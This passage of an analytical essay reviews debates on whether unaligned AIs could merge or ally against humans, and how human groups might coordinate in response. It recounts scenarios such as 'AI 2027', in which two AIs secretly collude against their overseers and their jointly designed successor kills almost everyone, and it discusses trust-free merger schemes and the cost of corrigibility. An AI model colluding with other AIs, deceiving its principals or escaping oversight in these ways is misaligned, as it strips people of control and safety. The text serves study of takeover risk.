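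This argument depends on what the other 90% do. Suppose there are 100 equally strong AIs, ten of them aligned. Under the toy game's rule, the aligned ten get 26% of the prize if they unite and the other 90 stay separate, but only 3.6% if the 90 unite as well. They also lose their bargaining power, because two rival blocs of 45 might compete for their support, but a single bloc of 90 does not need it. A secure 3.6% might still be better for people than a one-in-ten chance of everything, since even a small part of the universe would be plenty to live on. But a united majority might be able to take that share too.

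The thought experiment also assumes that each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. On Hubinger's view, either all 100 AIs would be aligned, with a probability of about 10%, or none would be, so having more of them would not raise the chance that at least one is aligned.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could also become casualties of a long war between AIs, but most of their paper concerns whether the first powerful AI can eliminate its rivals. In their simplest model, it succeeds if its attack takes less time than the second AI's delay in starting plus the time the second AI needs to prepare a defence. If the attack takes 30 days and the second AI starts 15 days late and needs 3 days to prepare a defence, the defence is ready on day 18 and both survive. The model assumes that AIs cannot make and keep bargains, which rules out value merging. A commenter on the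 draft pointed out that AIs able to make unbreakable agreements could make a multipolar world effectively unipolar.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a forum post, argues that unaligned AIs with different goals would join forces, and that people therefore can't count on staying safe by playing them off against one another. One commenter replied that aligned AIs would have the more natural alliance, because they share some concern for humanity. The commenter compared them to the democracies in the Second World War and the unaligned AIs to the Axis powers, whose alliance, formed out of necessity, would have fallen apart after a victory. But the Soviet Union and the Western Allies also had little in common beyond their enemy, and their coalition lasted long enough to win, so an alliance of unaligned AIs might too.

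People could lose power even if the AIs never formed a coalition. As Carlsmith noted in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), chimpanzees have no power even though no single person or institution rules the world. Competing AIs could leave people in the same position, so we can't tell how dangerous the future is just from knowing that it will be multipolar.

### AIs that belong to people

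Critch describes a multipolar failure that begins without any hostile AI. Companies hand their management over to AIs, and each board at first holds regular meetings to make sure that its automated chief executive understands what it wants. The meetings slow the company down, so each board tells its AI to act without the meetings in order to keep up with rivals. All the boards would prefer everyone to keep the meetings, but they never agree to do so. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another and eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

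Christiano asked at what point in this story the owners stop receiving the proceeds. A company whose AI served its shareholders could automate just as fully, join the same network of trade and still ask the shareholders what to do with the profits. If food became scarce, such an AI would work as hard to secure food as others worked to secure electricity. Christiano thought the story really described AIs that were not aligned with their owners. He saw more danger in a space race or a war between groups that saved and invested at different rates. He thought coordination between reasonably aligned AIs would be much like coordination between people.

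Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that small errors accumulate, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Critch thinks alignment declines because companies agree on simple aims, such as increasing production, but fail to agree on more complicated ones. This is similar to the reasoning behind the ninth failure, except that it involves human-owned companies instead of an unaligned coalition.

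Christiano's question is a strong objection to the story's ending, since it is hard to see why AIs that cared about their owners would let them suffocate. He and Critch disagreed less than it first appeared about the resources needed to look after people. Both thought the amount would be tiny in the long run, but Critch expected it to matter early on, when companies that ignored human values could quickly outgrow those that did not. The effect on growth is important because it accumulates. A company that loses a little output to board meetings falls only slightly behind, but if the meetings slow its growth every year, the gap keeps widening.

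### A jointly designed successor

The best-known story of AIs uniting against people is "AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, an American AI called Agent-5 and a Chinese one called DeepCent-2 have different goals, but neither cares about the people it works for, and they secretly agree to support each other against humans. In 2029, the two governments sign a treaty to replace both AIs with a successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to serve both countries, but it pursues a compromise between the goals of the two AIs that designed it, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

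Consensus-1, a fictional case of value merging, includes a way for two sides to merge without trusting each other. Both sides gradually replace their computer chips with new ones that run only the joint AI. If one side breaks the deal when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's. Either side can hide some old machines, but the joint AI will search for them. This removes the freedom that country A had, in Dai's story of the two countries and the die, to ignore the result.

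Unity is not the main cause of the harm in this ending, however. Before the deal, Agent-5 already controls its company and has the trust of the American government, and people have no aligned AI that could compete with it. The merger removes Agent-5's last powerful rival, which was also the only party that understood what Agent-5 was doing.

In the other ending, the American AI is aligned. It negotiates with the same Chinese AI, uses the same kind of joint successor to enforce the bargain, and secures most of the resources in space because its side is stronger. This roughly matches the strategy-stealing assumption, under which an aligned AI can use the same methods of coordination as an unaligned one and people receive a share that reflects their strength.

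In the AI Futures Project's less favourable follow-up scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two unaligned AIs combine their efforts in something like a corporate merger. They depend on each other, so neither can gain by betraying the other. They estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world, yet they negotiate 75% of space for themselves, leaving people with 25%. Their unity helps make them a serious threat, but they get such a large share because the aligned AI wants to avoid a destructive war and would rather accept less than risk losing everything. This is Christiano's seventh failure, in which a minority gains by making threats. The aligned AI must also ask permission before taking drastic action, a coordination burden its opponents do not have.

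Coordination is slow and disruptive even for the superhuman AIs in this story. They need almost a year to manufacture enough chips for the joint successor. For the first few months, they can enforce the deal only by having governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and carry out intrusive surveillance. The shutdown throws the economy into disarray. Governments then fit servers with devices that let inspectors check that nobody is training new AIs, and the data centres gradually reopen.

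Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, found the story's crisis and grand treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, but took them seriously because similar events often happen in the group's role-playing exercises. The scenario's author borrowed the joint successor from "AI 2027" after an ending without one ran into problems, and was unsure whether this reflected a real feature of the world or a lack of imagination.

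## How human groups could match a united coalition

Christiano thought that people who could not merge their values had acceptable alternatives to merging. Each would let a group act together now and decide later how to use its resources.

### Lotteries, dividends and votes

Humans could hold a lottery as a substitute for the kind of merger AIs might make. Suppose that 99 people each hold 1% of the world's resources and an AI coalition holds the last 1%. The 99 people stake everything they have, and one of them wins it all. Each person's expected share is still 1%, since each has a 1-in-99 chance of getting 99%. Like a merger between AIs, the lottery leaves one decision-maker in charge, which avoids the inefficiencies of governing a joint venture. It works even if the participants can't say what they want.

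A lottery on this scale is more drastic than necessary, because people can match ten united AIs by acting as one in groups of ten. If 990 people each hold 0.1% of the resources, they can run 99 lotteries with ten entrants each, and every winner will have 1%. Smaller lotteries also limit the damage a bad winner can do. If one person in twenty would do something terrible with the prize, a single lottery carries a 5% chance of disaster for everyone, while the 99 small ones would give about 5% of the resources to such people.

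The single lottery works only if the losers accept the result. After the draw, 98 people have lost everything but the winner has not yet collected, so the losers have the same reason to ignore the result as country A had in Dai's story about the die. The entrants could hand their property to a neutral party beforehand, but they would have to trust that party with 99% of the world. They would need this trust only until the winner collected, while the members of a joint venture need it for as long as the venture lasts.

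The winner also has to be able to legally own the prize. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends early work on a legal framework for property claims in space. Without one, a lottery for distant resources would give the winner a claim that nobody had to recognise.

How much wealth someone should put into the draw also depends on their attitude to risk. Someone who wants to fill galaxies with flourishing life may value 99% of everything ninety-nine times as much as 1%, but someone who mainly wants a long and comfortable life gains little from the extra 98%. The second person also has good reason to fear ending up with nothing, so it would be sensible for them to keep some wealth out of the draw.

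Christiano's variant postpones the lottery. People pool their resources now, take time to become wiser, and then bargain about how to use the universe. Bargaining before the lottery helps because nobody knows who will win, so nobody has a winner's interests to defend.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a kind of agreement that such bargaining could produce. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming, even if each would rather spend their own money on themselves. Suppose each of the 99 has one unit of resources. Each gets a value of 1 from a unit they spend on their private aims, and 0.05 from a unit that anyone spends on the shared cause. If they act separately, they all spend privately and get 1 each. If they all fund the cause, each gets 99 × 0.05, or 4.95. A lottery winner with no obligations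 would spend all 99 units privately, so each entrant's expected value would still be 1. Before the draw, all 99 would therefore prefer to commit the winner to funding the cause.

The winner would have to keep the commitment after the draw, when they could get 99 by breaking it and only 4.95 by keeping it. Forethought tentatively takes the argument as a reason to distribute power relatively widely, which counts against a lottery with one winner. If the draw were postponed, somebody would also have to manage the pool in the meantime, because an idle pool would fall behind the AIs. Waiting therefore requires some of the governance that an immediate draw avoids.

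Equal division involves no gamble. The members of a venture split what it produces and can then negotiate over how to use it. This works well for money, but in the comments under Christiano's post, Dai pointed out that useful resources also include strategic locations, reputations and technologies that take a long time to develop. A reputation, for example, can't be divided among ten partners. Equal shares also weaken the incentive to work, since each of ten partners receives only a tenth of what their extra effort earns. Loyal AIs could solve that incentive problem by doing the work.

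Members can use votes to restrict what a lottery winner or a venture's managers do. They might keep the power to forbid weapons that could kill everyone, for example, and leave all other spending alone. Such a narrow veto takes little effort to run, while wider voting powers would give skilled tacticians more to exploit. Christiano imagined a parliament with obscure rules that let supporters of one set of values gain by manoeuvres that others could not copy. He thought groups would need to keep the option of setting up a different system, and was unsure whether even that would be enough.

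Groups can also delegate decisions to parties they trust, which takes the least effort but has the most obvious risk. Christiano worried in the comments that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Those resources would then strengthen the coalition they were trying to match.

Christiano thought many of these procedures would work much better among people who want similar things or trust each other to behave decently. Otherwise a member might threaten to do something terrible with a share of the proceeds or with the lottery prize unless the others made concessions. People would therefore do best to team up with others they already trust. Taylor's proof allows this because the 99 groups don't need any agreement with one another. The proof is less useful to people nobody trusts, because they would have to compete alone.

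Christiano also argued that a majority can stop a minority outright. This requires one very large coalition instead of 99 small ones, but its members need to agree on much less. They can ban unaligned AIs without deciding how to use their own resources. Shah, in a summary posted under Christiano's post, accepted that people would probably keep their 99% if they had solved alignment and "aren't infighting amongst each other." The second condition is demanding because everyone benefits from a ban whether or not they help enforce it, and a country that kept trading with the AIs while others paid for enforcement might benefit most.

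### Whether governance is too hard

Dai's objection to these remedies relied on Hanson's view that governance is hard, but Hanson's writing gives some support to both sides. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he says he thinks existing governance mechanisms are less competent than many people believe, and that weak governance limits the size of organisations. His *Missing Coordination* lists cases where governments neglect apparently large gains. Cities use zoning to coordinate neighbours' land use, but their rules often push growth and poor people into other regions, and larger governments rarely intervene. Hanson has also argued that large countries should be more efficient than small ones because they have larger internal markets. Since they are not, he infers that their governments must be substantially less efficient.

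He also thinks the growth of organisations may have been the greatest change of the industrial era, and that a large improvement in governance may have caused it. If so, people might improve governance again. Hanson proposes futarchy, in which people vote on how to measure success and use betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve it. He hopes it would allow larger companies, alliances and perhaps even a world government. Outside business, futarchy needs simple and robust measures of success, which people who want flexible influence may not have. But while they are still gathering resources, they could use the market value of what the group owns, as a company does.

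Human governance may not have to meet a high standard. In the toy game with ten united AIs and 990 people, a group of ten people would have to lose 68% of its output to coordination costs before its members did as well alone. Those numbers are invented, and the game understates the harm from a cost that slows growth every year. Researchers could answer Dai better by giving the same AI to a single owner and to ten partners, then measuring how much less the partners achieved over several years.

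Hanson hopes that law would protect people. He compares a future with very capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly want a country that respects their property. If robots used the same laws to keep peace with people as they used among themselves, people could live well on what they already owned. Dai answered in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use laws among themselves, so only people would need them.

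AIs that never merged might also leave people out. European powers often fought one another, yet they divided up most of Africa with little fighting between them, and their treaties with African rulers gave those rulers little protection. However, one reader of Dai's post noted that most technologies have not disrupted centuries-long trends in how societies resolve conflicts. AIs that could not merge would probably still need some kind of law, and people could try to become part of it.

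### What an off switch costs

Dai's post also raises a problem for people who want to keep their AIs corrigible, meaning that their owners can shut them down or change them. Suppose a corrigible AI considers merging with an AI that no one controls. If the corrigible AI's owner can still shut down or change the merged agent, the other AI has given its resources to someone who could redirect them. If the owner can't, the merged agent is no longer corrigible. Dai concluded that such a merger seems impossible, and that human oversight might therefore make an AI less competitive.

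People may not lose much if their AIs cannot merge with unaligned AIs that hold only 1% of resources. But Dai's argument also covers AIs that are corrigible in different ways, such as two AIs with different owners, and this matters more because these AIs would have to form the 99 human coalitions. The owners could agree that either may shut down the joint agent, but each could then threaten a shutdown to win a quarrel. If a shutdown required both owners' consent, neither could stop the agent alone when it went wrong. They might let either owner pause it for a day and require both to agree before changing its goals. But to agree on such rules, the owners must solve the kind of governance problem that other AIs avoid by merging.

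Dai saw a wider conflict between corrigibility and competitiveness. In the comments under Christiano's post, Dai gave the example of a person playing chess against a superhuman AI, who can tell that the AI is taking better positions but can do nothing about it except hand over every decision to another AI that plays to win. Christiano replied that a corrigible AI need not wait for detailed orders. Its owner could ask it to acquire flexible influence and keep the owner in control, and the AI could work out which resources to pursue. Such an AI might see that a merger was worthwhile, but it would still need terms that left its owner in control.

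An answer to Dai would have to show that corrigible AIs can get most of the benefits of merging in other ways. They could sign contracts, if enforcement became cheap enough. They could also merge for a limited purpose. Two owners might set up a joint AI that only ran a chip factory or monitored a treaty, and keep full control of their other AIs. They would give up some flexibility over the factory, but a mistake in the joint AI's design would put less at risk than it would in a full merger.

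### AI as a mediator

AI could also make ordinary human agreements easier. The best-known experiment tested the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system put forward the statement with the best overall ranking, the members criticised it, and the system revised it. In a study with 5,734 participants, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views often moved closer together.

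This is evidence that AI can help with one part of bargaining, which is finding wording that people with different views can accept. But the participants didn't have to divide resources or keep promises. A group could agree on a statement about fairness and still disagree about who gets what.

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes later systems that might go further. The design Forethought considers most achievable would interview 3 to 300 people privately, map their disagreements, and revise a proposal until it had broad support. In a more ambitious design for negotiations, each party would have an AI delegate, and a neutral AI would listen to all the delegates in confidence and search for a deal.

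Even with confidentiality, some people would lie. Suppose a patent is worth 50 to its seller and 60 to a buyer, and the mediator sets the price halfway between the figures they report. If both report honestly, the price is 55. If the buyer reports 52 and the seller is honest, the price falls to 51. But if the seller also lies and reports 58, the mediator finds no possible deal, and both miss a sale that would have benefited them. Forethought acknowledges impossibility theorems showing that no design can entirely remove this temptation without giving up many good deals, but hopes for designs in which lying rarely helps the liar.

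Two of its other ideas would help with enforcement. An AI arbitrator could settle disputes cheaply and release money the parties had deposited in advance. An AI auditor could inspect a company's confidential records, answer questions both sides had agreed on, and then delete the data. A group that ran a lottery or divided its profits could use both. But Forethought says that high-stakes negotiation needs better security than is possible today. It also says that nobody has solved how to make delegates serve people's deeper interests instead of pleasing them in the short term.

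In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, proposed using delegates on a much larger scale. The economist Ronald Coase had argued that people can negotiate efficient solutions to problems such as noise and pollution if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing. Bargaining is usually too expensive when thousands of people are involved, but Krier suggested that AI agents could do it for them. The proposal mainly makes bargaining cheaper, and it still relies on public institutions to decide who has which rights and to enforce the deals.

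AI delegates can fail even when they are loyal to the people they represent. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* warns that AI agents working for different people may not start with the same beliefs about one another's private information. Torges argues that aligning AI systems is not enough to prevent disastrous bargaining failures between them.

The wider research programme dates from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), in which Allan Dafoe and colleagues divided the subject into understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments and building institutions. Commitments and institutions are the most relevant to enforcement. A more recent report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), lists collusion between AIs as a danger alongside conflict and failures to coordinate.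 Research on cooperation is in tension with some methods for keeping AI safe, which depend on AIs competing with or checking one another. Critch favoured more research on cooperation between AIs, but in an exchange with him Christiano thought that improving coordination among existing people and institutions was generally more valuable.

Whether unaligned AIs would gain as much as people from these tools depends on what the AIs can already do. If they could merge, they would have little use for an arbitrator, so arbitration would help people catch up. Otherwise, they might gain as much as people do. Forethought also warns that confidential coordination could help companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup. Public discussion tools seem safer in this respect. People would also have to trust the mediator. If it ran on the same unaligned model as their rivals, it would have access to every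 human group's private limits and could steer the groups towards bad deals.

### States and companies in 2026

Governments and AI companies have begun to test whether they can act together, and three proposals appeared in November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. As The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, so it would be hard to show that any of them had broken the promise on testing.

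On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked all countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. He wants independent oversight to back the framework. The request extends to the governments that stayed out of the Paris Call, but it obliges none of them to act, and the overseer would have only the powers they chose to give it.

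Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office said Britain would seek the agreement during its 2027 G20 presidency. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it could bring in the two most important absentees from Paris. The compact is still only a proposal. Independent checks would make it easier to detect a country that broke the rules, but the others would still have to agree on a penalty and be willing to impose it.

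None of these proposals comes close to creating a coalition that could stop unaligned AIs outright. They also test cooperation early, and governments may cooperate more readily once they face a visible enemy. Hanson expects a first attempt at world government to promise too much and inspire little loyalty, partly because countries tend to unite against outside threats and a world government would face none. A hostile group of AIs could be such a threat, if people recognised it in time.
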